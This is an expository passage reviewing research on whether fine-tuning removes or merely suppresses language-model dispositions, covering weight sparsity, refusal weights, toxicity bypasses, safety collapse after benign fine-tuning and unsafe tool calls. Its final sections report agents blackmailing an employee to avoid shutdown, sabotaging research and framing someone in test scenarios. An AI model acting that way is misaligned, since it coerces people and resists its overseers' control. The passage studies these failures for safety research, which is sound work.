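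Rounding works somewhat like a menu cost. The value the network computes with stays fixed until the desired change is large enough, then jumps. Meanwhile, the master copy adds up the changes that are too small to show, as if Mankiw's firm privately tracked its ideal price and printed a new catalogue once the gap was wide enough. After about thirteen typical steps in the same direction, a weight of 0.01 crosses the threshold and its bfloat16 value changes. Rounding therefore delays a small correction but does not prevent it if the pressure is consistent. If the pressure keeps changing direction, the steps largely cancel in the master copy too.

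If small changes accumulate, more weights should become visibly different as training continues. Wu and colleagues compared saved copies of two models, with 1 and 4 billion weights, taken during RL with PPO, and found that the altered share grew gradually. Mukherjee and colleagues had seen the same during a PRIME run, although there the unchanged share seemed to settle at around 80 per cent. The lowest unchanged shares that Zhu and colleagues report for RL, 36 and 38 per cent, come from an unusually long training effort on varied tasks. Training length is not the only factor, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero still had 86 per cent of its weights unchanged after 8,000 steps, at least by the fixed tolerance.

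### When rounding makes small errors permanent

Some training software saves memory by not keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights. Any update too small to change the bfloat16 weight by itself is then lost for good. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, studied this in models that control robots from images and instructions. Four of twelve open codebases for such models had a default or documented recipe that trains full weight matrices this way.

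In Singh's runs without the copy, rounding erased at least 79 per cent of the updates to bfloat16 weights, as measured every 100 steps. When SmolVLA, one of the models, was trained with the copy, at most 0.2 per cent of its weights stayed the same in a step. Losing the updates made the robots less successful. At its default learning rate, a larger model, π0.5, succeeded in 89.0 per cent of simulated trials without the copy and 97.7 per cent with it. At a tenth of that rate, it succeeded in 5.1 per cent without the copy and 80.9 per cent with it. The training loss fell both with and without the copy, so it was of little use in detecting the difference.

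Rounding without a master copy creates a real inaction band, which can preserve much larger errors than Mankiw's. His firm compares its whole error with the cost of changing its price, whereas rounding applies to each step separately. A weight can therefore stay far from its best value indefinitely if every step towards that value is too small to change the rounded weight.

However, the band does not especially favour dispositions that have little effect on the loss. Its width depends on the size of the weight, and with Adam a weak gradient is at a disadvantage mainly when other tasks use the same weights.

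### Whether precision is the whole explanation

When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate so that more updates exceeded the rounding threshold, most of the sparsity disappeared. They still argue that limited precision amplifies the sparsity rather than causing it. The optimiser keeps its totals in 32 bits, so a weight that looks unchanged after thousands of steps must have received weak or inconsistent updates. The difference between weights that receive consistent updates and those that do not still needs an explanation.

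They argue that the pretrained network itself steers which weights change. They compared five models that different developers had trained by RL from the same starting model, using different data and algorithms. In one layer, the weights altered in any two of these models overlapped by about 58 per cent (weights altered in both as a share of those altered in either), compared with about 44 per cent expected by chance. They then rotated and reordered the weights of two layers in another model, in ways meant to leave the network's function intact. After training, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those layers but remained high elsewhere.

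Zhu and colleagues also found that RL tends to avoid changing *principal weights*, the ones that contribute most to a matrix's strongest patterns, while SFT disturbed those patterns much more. This could help explain why RL often preserves earlier abilities better, but no one has shown that old valuations depend on these patterns.

The account based on familiar training text may also be partly right. Text unlike the model's own could push weights more consistently in one direction, so that small steps add up instead of cancelling. Miahi and Belilovsky tested a mild case of this by training the model on answers it had generated up to 31 steps earlier. More than 98.5 per cent of the bfloat16 weights still stayed the same at each step. Answers that recent are probably close to what the model would write, so the test is weak evidence about truly unfamiliar text. The effect of the type of text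 is also hard to separate from that of the learning rate, which is usually lower in RL than in SFT.

Users run the rounded version of a released model, and in that version the unchanged weights do have their old values. The 32-bit measurements, however, rule out the stronger claim that training exerted no pressure on those weights.

### Small changes of other kinds

Long before the work on sparsity, researchers knew that fine-tuning can succeed with very few adjustable numbers. In 2020 Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa by adjusting only 200 numbers, which a fixed random projection spread over all the model's weights. This achieved 90 per cent of the performance of full fine-tuning on a paraphrase-recognition test. They called the smallest number of adjustable values that is enough for a task its *intrinsic dimension*. LoRA, introduced the following year,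 turned a similar idea into a practical method.

RL seems to need especially few trainable parameters. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which rank-one LoRA matched full RL fine-tuning. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris and colleagues, 2026) used RL to bring a Qwen2.5 model to 91 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems by training only 13 parameters. SFT needed updates at least a hundred times larger to do as well. These results probably depend on the model already having most of the ability, so that training only has to bring it out.

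This can be true even though Mukherjee and colleagues measured nearly full rank, because deleting entries from a simple change can raise its rank to the maximum, as the diagonal example shows. Rounding also deletes entries, depending on the size of each weight, so it can make a simple change look complicated.

The measured rank also depends on the cutoff used for counting. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) counts how many of the patterns in an SFT update exceed a given fraction of the strongest one. With a cutoff of 1 per cent, an update to a small Qwen model scores 0.97 out of 1, and random noise scores almost 1. With a cutoff of 10 per cent, the update scores 0.79 and noise 0.96. For SmolLM2, another small model, the update's score drops to 0.46. These are SFT updates, so they do not directly test the RL result, but they show that a rank close to the maximum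 is a poor measure of how complicated the learned change is.

SFT may change nearly every weight, but many of those changes are redundant. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu et al., 2023) describes a method called DARE, which deletes a random 90 per cent or more of the changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. The models often performed almost as well as before.

### Where a model's refusals are stored

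Even a small change could destroy a disposition if it affected the right weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei and colleagues looked for such weights for safety behaviour in Llama 2 chat models. They scored each weight by how much it mattered for refusing harmful requests and for ordinary tasks, then picked out those that mattered mainly for refusing. Removing these weights, about 3 per cent of the total, made the models much more willing to answer harmful requests but preserved most of their general ability.

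Wei and colleagues froze the weights that the models' refusals depended on, but fine-tuning still undermined the models' safety by changing other weights. So even if removing some weights stops a behaviour, the behaviour may also depend on others.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* (2025) casts further doubt on the idea that models store safety behaviour separately. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for directions of change in the weights of Llama and Qwen models that would affect safety but not general usefulness. Directions that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour, and harmful and harmless prompts activated overlapping representations. The two studies are compatible, because a few weights can be critical to refusing even if refusing also relies on parts of the network that the model uses for many other things.

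Stale valuations, such as an outdated preference for keys, are harder to check than refusals, which researchers can test directly. Nobody has a list of the weights behind such a valuation, so there is no way to check whether a later training run altered them.

### Why counting weights does not settle the matter

Fine-tuning that changes few weights can still alter a model's old dispositions. The clearest cases are tiny updates that change behaviour broadly. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad responses, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced this effect with a single rank-one LoRA addition in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

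In a model with 14 billion weights, a rank-one change to one matrix of 5,000 rows and 14,000 columns alters at most 70 million weights, or half a per cent of the total. It can be described completely with 19,000 numbers. By either measure it is far smaller than a typical RL update, yet a change of this kind can affect how the model answers questions on many subjects. The model's earlier good behaviour may still be recoverable, but the small number of altered weights does not establish that.

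The freezing experiment by Wei and colleagues is a different kind of counterexample, because fine-tuning weakened refusal even though the weights that seemed most important for refusing never changed. A disposition also depends on the inputs such weights receive and on how the rest of the network uses their output, so changes elsewhere can suppress it.

A dense update doesn't show that fine-tuning removed old dispositions either, because nearly every weight may have moved a little without much effect on a particular behaviour. The success of DARE suggests that many of the weight changes SFT makes are unnecessary even for the task it was teaching. They may matter just as little to what the model had learned before.

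Sparse updates can also be surprisingly fragile. Wu and colleagues merged pairs of fine-tuned models with 7 billion weights each, using standard methods such as averaging their weights. On school mathematics problems, the merged SFT models did better than the average of their two parents, while the merged RL models did worse. The RL models had changed in nearly unrelated directions, even though RL runs from a common starting model tend to alter many of the same weights, so knowing which weights changed is not enough to tell what the changes do.

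The change in a model's outputs is a more relevant measure, but it depends on which prompts researchers use. A fine-tuned model may answer the training prompts almost exactly as it did before, but those answers do not show whether fine-tuning changed a disposition that the training prompts do not bring out.

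## Suppressed or removed: what later fine-tuning brings back

When fine-tuning stops a model from doing something, it may have removed the mechanism behind the behaviour or only suppressed it. *Removal* means that the mechanism is gone, so restoring the disposition takes as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. *Suppression* means that the mechanism remains and a little training can reactivate it. Most experiments on the question point to suppression, but they provide less evidence about why old behaviour comes back, and few of them include the comparison with a model that never had the disposition, which is needed to test for removal.

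### Behaviour, probes and relearning

The simplest test is to give the model prompts that used to bring out the behaviour and count how often it still appears. This can show that a disposition survives but not that it is gone, because the test may not include a prompt that would trigger it. Backdoors, for example, have returned after they seemed to be completely erased.

An internal readout is instead based on the network's internal activity. It is usually a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to detect something from that activity, such as whether a story contains a twist. A successful probe may be detecting knowledge rather than a disposition, because a network can hold information without acting on it. For example, a model with no inclination to insult anyone still has to be able to recognise an insult.

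The relearning test retrains the model on the old behaviour and counts the steps it needs. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his own memory this way. Lists of syllables that he could no longer recite took him less time to learn again than they had the first time, and he called the difference *savings*. For a network, the savings are

1 − (steps to relearn) / (steps for a model that never had the disposition to learn it).

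Savings of zero mean removal, and savings close to one mean suppression.

A toy model shows why two networks that behave alike can relearn at different speeds. The strength of a behaviour is *gs*, where *s* is the strength of the machinery that produces it and *g* is how far open the gate in front of that machinery is. Retraining moves *gs* towards 1 by gradient descent on the loss (1 − *gs*)²/2, with a step size of 0.01. One network has intact machinery behind a closed gate, with *s* = 1 and *g* = 0. Another never had the behaviour, and starts with *s* = *g* = 0.01. Neither visibly shows the behaviour before retraining. The first network reaches half strength after about 60 steps, and the second after about 460. The gradient on the gate is proportional to *s*, so the gate opens faster when the machinery behind it is strong.

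The figure of 60 steps means little without the 460, because language models learn many behaviours quickly, and any model might learn this one from a few examples. Only a comparison with how fast a model that never had the disposition learns it can distinguish suppression from removal. That control also has to match the first model in other respects. If it lacks related skills too, it will learn more slowly for that reason, and the savings will look larger than they are.

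### Wrappers and quick revival

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) ran the relearning test with such a control. They trained small language models to count letters in strings generated by an artificial grammar. In one setting, the models had to count *a*s in 99.9 per cent of the pretraining examples for this task and *b*s in 0.1 per cent. They were then fine-tuned only on counting *b*s, often in strings that contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. A model could get those right by counting the *a*s as before and adding one.

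The fine-tuned models seemed to suppress the old ability without removing it. They soon gave wrong answers when asked to count *a*s, yet researchers could still recover the correct number from the models' inner layers with a probe. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought the old answers back, while performance on the new task fell. Jain and colleagues call this kind of change a *wrapper*, meaning a small, localised change on top of an otherwise intact ability. The results were clearest when the fine-tuning learning rate was a hundredth of the pretraining rate. At a tenth, the probe sometimes lost accuracy, which suggests that fine-tuning had begun to damage the old ability.

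They then retrained the fine-tuned models to count *a*s. A control model, which had learned to count *b*s but not *a*s in pretraining, needed about 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy, and did so only at the higher learning rate. Fine-tuned models whose pretraining had included plenty of *b*s were doing well again after 100 to 1,000 steps, roughly 80 to 98 per cent fewer than the control. Those whose pretraining had included hardly any *b*s took about 3,000 steps, only a third fewer. Deleting a few neurons had restored the old answers in this same setting, so even a largely intact mechanism may take a while to retrain.

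A second experiment used models trained to write simple children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them in several ways to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Their control had seen no twists in pretraining. One of the fine-tuning methods brought the share of stories with a twist down to 12 per cent, the same as in the control, which makes the comparison easy to read:

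| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists trained out, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists trained out, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Models that had once written twists relearned them faster, though the control caught up by 3,000 steps. Nearly all the percentages Jain and colleagues report are multiples of a sixteenth, so each may be based on very few stories. The training loss is firmer evidence. In the models that had once written twists, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

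In the first 30 steps, the share of twists rose by 44 points in one fine-tuned model and 32 in the other. It also rose by 19 points in the control, which had nothing to revive, so roughly half of the early rise in the fine-tuned models was ordinary learning.

### A bypass around toxic language

Preference training can also leave old mechanisms in place. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found this in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* by tracing how such training makes GPT-2 medium, a small and fairly old language model, less toxic.

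Each layer of such a model contains thousands of neurons, each with a *key*, the pattern it responds to, and a *value*, a direction it adds to the model's running internal state in proportion to its response. To find the values that promote toxic language, Lee and colleagues trained a probe that recognised toxic comments with 94 per cent accuracy, then looked for neurons whose values pointed the same way as the probe's direction. Some of these values promoted swear words and others insults such as "idiots".

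Lee and colleagues then trained the model by DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic language, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic values and the other weights they compared hardly changed, with cosine similarities to the originals above 0.99. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had together shifted the model's internal state, so that it matched the keys of the toxic neurons less closely. When they made seven of those keys ten times larger, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as it had after DPO.

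A neuron adds *mv* to the internal state, where *v* is its value and *m* is how strongly it responds, so the gradient on *v* is proportional to *m*. This kind of bypass therefore protects the neuron's value, because training can barely change *v* once the neuron has almost stopped responding. The tendency to write toxic text had become largely masked.

Lee and colleagues did not retrain the model or compare it with one that had never learned toxic language. But enlarging seven keys teaches the model nothing new about insults, so the result is hard to explain unless the machinery for producing them was still there. Lee and colleagues suspect the changes were small and widely spread because DPO penalises departures from the original model's outputs. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned without such a penalty and found changes confined to a few neurons. If that explanation is right, how a disposition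 is suppressed depends on the training method, though the disposition survived under both methods.

### Safety behaviour and the elasticity theory

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues reported that further fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples could undo the safety training of widely used chat models. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data with nothing harmful in it weakened refusals, though less severely. Such data do not appear to teach anything about dangerous requests, so it is not obvious why they should bring the old behaviour back.

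One answer is that models tend to return to whatever they learned from the most data. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this *elasticity* and derives it from the link between prediction and compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, by giving likely words short codes. A word with a predicted probability of one half takes one bit, and a word with a predicted probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. The average code length equals the training loss, so training a model on several datasets amounts to finding one code for all of them. Because the model has limited capacity, the compressed text is shortest overall when the code mainly suits the largest dataset.

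Ji and colleagues consider a large dataset, which stands for pretraining, a much smaller one for safety training, and a still smaller one for later fine-tuning. As the last dataset grows, the model compresses both of the others less well. According to their theorem, the damage to each is inversely proportional to its size, up to constant factors:

(size of dataset) × (shift away from that dataset) ≈ the same for both.

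They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the safety data, a disturbance moves the model about 10,000 times further from what it learned in safety training than from what it learned in pretraining.

The theorem assumes that the model fits all three datasets together, but in practice developers train on them one after another, and the pretraining data are absent from the later stages. The inverse relation also doesn't follow from mixing alone. If a model fits the mixture perfectly and the datasets do not overlap, adding a little new data cuts the share of each older dataset by the same fraction, so the loss on both rises by the same amount, whatever their sizes. The inverse relation needs further assumptions, including a particular long-tailed distribution of probability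 over responses, which Ji and colleagues name as the main limitation of their theory.

Their experiments test two predictions. The first is *resistance*, the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behaviour. To measure it, they split a fine-tuning dataset into three parts and saved a copy of the model after training on each. They then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some of the gaps were large, such as 0.167 against 0.235, and others negligible, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. But the two directions use different target texts, and the earlier copies' answers may be easier to predict, which would lower the loss even without resistance.

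*Rebound* is a model's tendency to return faster to its earlier behaviour when training has pushed it further away. Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models given more examples in the first round initially scored higher for positivity or safety, but their scores fell faster in the second round and ended lower. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

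The faster fall is unsurprising, since gradient descent shrinks a larger error by a larger amount at each step. The worse final result does need an explanation, and elasticity is one. Another is that training on thousands of positive reviews also improves a model's general grasp of sentiment, which it can then use to write negative ones. Larger models may likewise fall faster because they learn anything faster. Because the negative examples taught the opposite behaviour directly, the experiments needed a control that learned the same material for the first time.

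### Broken safety routing

The more recent *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places the weakness in the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 chat models extra safety training, with either 256 or about 10,000 examples, until the models answered none of the harmful requests in a standard test. They then fine-tuned the models on 100 ordinary instruction examples. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models answered afterwards and their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects and on which guessing earns 25 per cent.

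| Model and number of safety examples | Harmful requests answered, full fine-tuning | Harmful requests answered, LoRA | MMLU before | MMLU after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 256 | 85.7% | 24.5% | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| Llama, 10,000 | 59.6% | 11.0% | 63.1% | 47.2% |
| Qwen, 256 | 72.4% | 0.1% | 74.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen, 10,000 | 67.5% | 2.5% | 73.7% | 68.7% |

Guo and colleagues describe the damage to other abilities as mild, which is fair for Qwen, but the Llama models lost between a third and two-fifths of their MMLU score above guessing. Because that damage was so broad, the Llama results are poor evidence that safety is especially fragile. The Qwen results are more convincing, because refusals collapsed while general knowledge stayed nearly intact. The small effect of LoRA on Qwen suggests that the size or kind of update mattered as well as the content of the examples. Choosing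 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety training did not prevent the collapse in Llama.

To see how fine-tuning had changed the Llama model, Guo and colleagues converted the internal state at each layer into scores for possible first words of the reply. In the safe model, the scores of words that begin a refusal rose above the others in the late layers. After fine-tuning, those scores still rose, but the scores of words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and further. Some of what produces a refusal was evidently still active, but something else was overriding it.

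One of Guo and colleagues' further results seems weaker than they take it to be. They copied the last layer's output, at the position where the reply begins, from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9 per cent of the preference for refusing. But after the last layer, the network only rescales this output and converts it into word scores. Copying it therefore almost copies the safe model's choice of first word, wherever in the network the fault lies.

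They also measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. After fine-tuning, this sensitivity rose 11-fold in part of the last layer, while the same measure for a test of science knowledge rose 1.2-fold. They treat the rise for refusals as the mechanism of the failure. But they calculate sensitivity from the gradients of a refusal's log-probability, which tend to be small when a refusal is nearly certain and large when it is unlikely. A model that has stopped refusing would probably show a rise for that reason alone.

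Refusals also came back easily. Ten safety examples reduced harmful answers to zero after the fine-tuning on 100 examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting the reply with an apology cut harmful answers from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in one Llama model and from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the other. Guo and colleagues conclude that the knowledge behind refusals had survived. Their evidence is suggestive, but it lacks the control that Jain and colleagues used, because nobody counted how many examples a comparable model without safety training would need. Ten might greatly reduce harmful answers in that model too. Almost any model trained on enough text would also naturally continue an apology with a refusal.

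### Expression and internal trace

A trait can remain detectable inside a model whose behaviour no longer shows it. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tracked the behaviour and the internal trace of a harmless trait, a preference for owls. They used *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait to another through data unrelated to that trait.

A Qwen2.5 model was fine-tuned on 90 examples until it named an owl whenever it was asked to choose an animal. This teacher model then wrote thousands of number sequences, and any that contained words were discarded. A fresh copy of the original model was trained on the remaining sequences and then wrote new ones. This process was repeated for ten generations in each of three lineages.

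The first generation named an owl in 55.6 per cent of its answers and the tenth in 21.1 per cent. The original model never did so in 300 answers. The internal probe measured how far each model had moved from the original in the same direction as the teachers. In one of the later layers, this distance fell much less than the share of owl answers, from about 75 per cent of the teachers' value in the first generation to 58 per cent in the tenth.

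The difference between the two declines doesn't by itself show that anything was suppressed. Suppose the log-odds of naming an owl rise linearly with the probe's reading, and the original model names one about once in 670 answers. A line from that rate through the first generation's rate gives 21 per cent at the tenth generation's reading, which is the rate Vo and colleagues observed. I chose the starting rate to fit, so this doesn't establish that the relation is linear, but it does show how a modest weakening inside a model can produce a large drop in behaviour.

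The contrast was sharper without the system prompt, the standing instruction used throughout training. The tenth-generation models then named no owls in 180 answers, although the probe's reading stayed positive on every prompt. But that reading had also dropped to between 26 and 29 per cent of the teachers' value, and the same straight line would predict only about three owls in 180 answers. A weaker trace could therefore explain much of the absence of owls.

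The sign of the reading is poor evidence as well, because it was also positive along a comparison direction that Vo and colleagues built from two sets of prompts about dolphins. Their steering experiment is more persuasive. They took the average difference between a tenth-generation model's internal state and the original's, scaled it up, and added it to the original model as it wrote. Without the system prompt, the original model then named an owl in 18.9 per cent of its answers. Differences from lineages that had no trait to pass on never produced an owl.

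Each generation began as a fresh copy of the original model, so the trait was passed on through data rather than persisting in one network. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three lineages because their teachers produced plenty of usable number sequences, so the rate of decline may not be typical. The experiment is still relevant to fine-tuning because a model can score zero for a behaviour and yet retain a trace strong enough to produce it once something amplifies that trace.

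### Why old behaviour returns

At least three things could explain why harmful answers return after harmless fine-tuning. The old disposition may be protected, as in the elasticity theory. The newer safety behaviour may be so weakly learned that almost any disturbance breaks it. Or the model may relearn the old behaviour from the later data.

Lee and colleagues give good evidence that old machinery can survive, but protection also implies that older dispositions have an advantage over newer ones. Refusals came back easily in the experiments by Guo and colleagues, which counts against this. If quick recovery is a sign of surviving machinery, then a behaviour reinforced with a few hundred examples also survives when later training overrides it. Old and new dispositions may both persist, with the most recent training determining which of them shows.

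If refusals are fragile because they are weakly learned, more safety training should make them sturdier. Going from 256 safety examples to about 10,000 did help, but not by much. It lowered the rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning from 85.7 to 59.6 per cent in Llama, and from 72.4 to 67.5 per cent in Qwen. This is the opposite of rebound, in which more training in one direction led to a worse result later. An important difference is that Ji and colleagues followed up with examples of the opposite behaviour, whereas Guo and colleagues used harmless ones.

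Ordinary instruction data could plausibly teach compliance afresh. Every example shows a model doing what a user asks, so a model could learn to comply more readily with all requests, including dangerous ones. The higher scores for compliant first words fit this explanation, but they also fit the other two, because a weaker tendency to refuse would make compliance more likely too.

An image generator can regain content that its fine-tuning data did not contain. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, fine-tuned the image model FLUX.1 on pictures of Pokémon, none of which had an artist's signature. When prompts mentioned signatures, the model put them on 3 per cent of its images before fine-tuning and 25 per cent afterwards. It must have learned what signatures are in earlier training. But fine-tuning may have taught it to follow prompts more literally, so new learning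 may also have contributed to the increase.

Kim and colleagues also tested models trained to avoid nudity. The share of unsafe images rose from 3.9 to 20.0 per cent when both the safety training and the later fine-tuning used LoRA, and from 9.2 to 13.6 per cent when both changed all the weights. When the safety training changed all the weights and the later fine-tuning used LoRA, the share fell slightly, from 9.2 to 8.9 per cent. Fine-tuning on the same pictures can therefore bring old content back under some training methods but not others.

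A cleaner test would compare an ordinary language model with one whose pretraining data contained no harmful instructions, giving both the same safety training and the same harmless fine-tuning. If both models then answered harmful requests equally often, the fine-tuning itself would be responsible. If the ordinary model answered them much more often, it must have been relying on something it learned in pretraining.

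None of these explanations requires the old disposition to have had little effect on the fine-tuning loss. Toxic language raised the loss under DPO, and so did plot twists once the model was fine-tuned to eliminate them. They stopped adding much to the loss only after the model had learned to avoid them. These cases support the claim that the machinery behind a behaviour can remain after the behaviour stops, and show that this can happen even when training pushes strongly against the behaviour.

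The dispositions that came back had enormous support before fine-tuning began, so their return doesn't show that a disposition under weak pressure would be even more likely to survive. GPT-2 learned toxic language from a large collection of web text, and nearly all of one model's training in counting was on counting *a*s. Much of what produces these dispositions also has other uses, since predicting human writing well requires information about how people insult each other. A preference for keys would have support only from a maze game, and whatever produces it may have no other use to the agent once the chests are unlocked.

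## Dispositions that reappear in situations training did not cover

Even a very harmful disposition can survive training if no training situation brings it out. Developers cannot train on every situation a model will meet, so some dispositions are bound to be missed. Much of the evidence comes from models that behave well in conversation but worse as *agents*, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision.

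Training in one situation usually changes behaviour in others too, because the same weights serve both. To include this spillover in the toy model, suppose a language model complies with harmful requests 95 per cent of the time, both in chat and as an agent, and safety training in chat lowers its log-odds of complying there by 8. It then complies in about 0.6 per cent of chats. If a quarter of the shift carries over to agent tasks, it still complies in 72 per cent of them. If 60 per cent carries over, it complies in 14 per cent. Once the model rarely complies in chat, the gradient is small, so more training of the same kind would do little to change its behaviour as an agent.

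Bad behaviour in a situation that training did not cover does not prove that an old disposition survived. The model may have had no settled tendency there, or later training may have created one by accident, for instance by rewarding it for completing tasks with tools. Either would be a failure of generalisation. Testing a copy of the model saved before safety training can separate these cases. Suppose the model blackmails people in 60 per cent of tests after safety training. If the earlier copy did so in 65 per cent, training barely changed an existing tendency. If the earlier copy did so in 5 per cent, something in the training produced the behaviour.

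### Refusals that do not carry over to tools

*Tool calls*, the commands an agent uses to operate other software, are a simple test of spillover. In *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026), a language model received 400 harmful requests in two formats. One was an ordinary chat message. The other added a description of the agent's role, instructions for using tools and specifications of the available tools. The model refused 58 per cent of the requests in the first format and 3 per cent in the second.

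The mismatch also appears in *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which covers 2,304 prompts and five models. A model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted the safety of its tool calls. In some cases, models made unsafe tool calls for as many as 66 per cent of the requests they refused in chat. In four of the models, the internal signal behind chat refusals was weaker when the model selected an action. Restoring that signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models, so the weaker signal cannot fully explain the mismatch.

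Both comparisons are between formats, not between earlier and later versions of a model. They fit equally well with the idea that safety training left an old willingness to comply untouched outside chat and the idea that training in tool use taught the models to make a tool call whenever a user asks for one.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) compares models before and after they were trained to refuse harmful requests in plain text. The training data contained no tool calls, and the models were tested on 296 harmful behaviours that the training had not included. After training, the share of harmful requests for which the model called a tool fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 in Hermes-3 and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. A smaller Llama model also made fewer harmful calls, but it made fewer legitimate ones too, so it may just have become more reluctant to use tools.

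Training on text without tool calls corrected much of an old tendency to make them in two of these models, and much less of it in another. With only one run per model, the exact figures are uncertain, but the range is wide enough to show that the absence of tool calls from the training data does not determine what happens to the tendency.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known case of an agent misbehaving after chat-based safety training comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In 2025 the company reported that models from several developers sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent reads a company's emails and learns that an employee who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which the agent can use to blackmail him. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that earlier Claude models blackmailed him up to 96 per cent of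 the time, with Claude Opus 4 doing so most often.

In a longer technical post with the same title, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) consider three explanations. Safety training might have encouraged the behaviour by mistake, or other training, such as capability training, might have generalised badly. Third, safety training might have left a gap, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They think this third explanation is largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat without tools. In their view, the model treats the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acts as an AI would in such a story, a pattern it probably learned from science fiction.

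The most direct evidence comes from a smaller model that Anthropic put through a scaled-down version of its later training, concentrating on safety data. The rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly and levelled off early. If the safety data had been encouraging blackmail, the rate should have risen. Fading spillover from chat would also produce an early plateau.

This result counts against the first explanation more than the second. Opus 4 had received plenty of both safety and capability training, but this run concentrated on safety data, so it cannot show what large amounts of capability training would do. Kutasov and colleagues also point out that misbehaviour decreased during RL in a baseline model, but the RL used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so this finding has the same limitation.

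Other evidence concerns the link with stories. In a test where the agent could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, though the rate was still quite high under the name Claude. This suggests that safety training attached good behaviour partly to the character called Claude and did less to change what the model expected of AIs in general.

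Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change those expectations by training a base model, one that had only been pretrained, on 14 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of stories about well-behaved AIs. The stories did not focus on blackmail or anything else in the test. After the same ordinary chat fine-tuning, this model misbehaved significantly less often than one not trained on the stories. A larger mixture of stories and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's text on how Claude should behave, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

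These experiments show that training on documents before fine-tuning can influence what an agent does much later. They are weaker evidence about where the blackmail came from, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. A direct test would be to remove stories about dangerous AIs from the pretraining data and check whether the blackmail disappeared.

If Anthropic is right about the source, the tendency to blackmail added almost nothing to the loss because the safety data rarely included situations in which the model could blackmail anyone. Training that included such situations could have penalised it heavily.

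### Training on the situation itself

Training on situations similar to the test was less effective than one might expect. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of *honeypots*, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, structured like the test. They sampled responses and kept about 10,000 in which the assistant did not misbehave. Supervised fine-tuning on these transcripts reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour from 22 to 15 per cent across tests for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

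The effect may have been small partly because the habit added little to the training loss. If the model already resists temptation 78 per cent of the time, and the training examples are its own responses from those occasions, then eliminating the habit would lower the loss on a whole transcript by −ln 0.78, or about 0.25. The transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens, so that is less than 0.0001 per token. Nearly all the remaining loss comes from the unpredictable wording of the responses. This calculation assumes that the model gave in about as often in the training scenarios as in the tests, in which case every example exposed the disposition despite its small effect on the loss.

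Better responses greatly reduced misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues generated new ones with an extra instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to act openly within established rules, then deleted the instruction before training. The assistant still refused the bait in every transcript, but it discussed the ethics of the choice more often. The best version reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per cent, and increasing the data from about 29 to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1 per cent.

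The paper concludes that a model learns more from good reasons than from good actions alone. A stronger training signal may also have contributed. A response written under an instruction that is then removed for training is less like what the model would write unprompted, so it raises the loss and produces larger gradients. The comparison changed both the content of the responses and their distance from the model's own writing, so it does not show how much each contributed.

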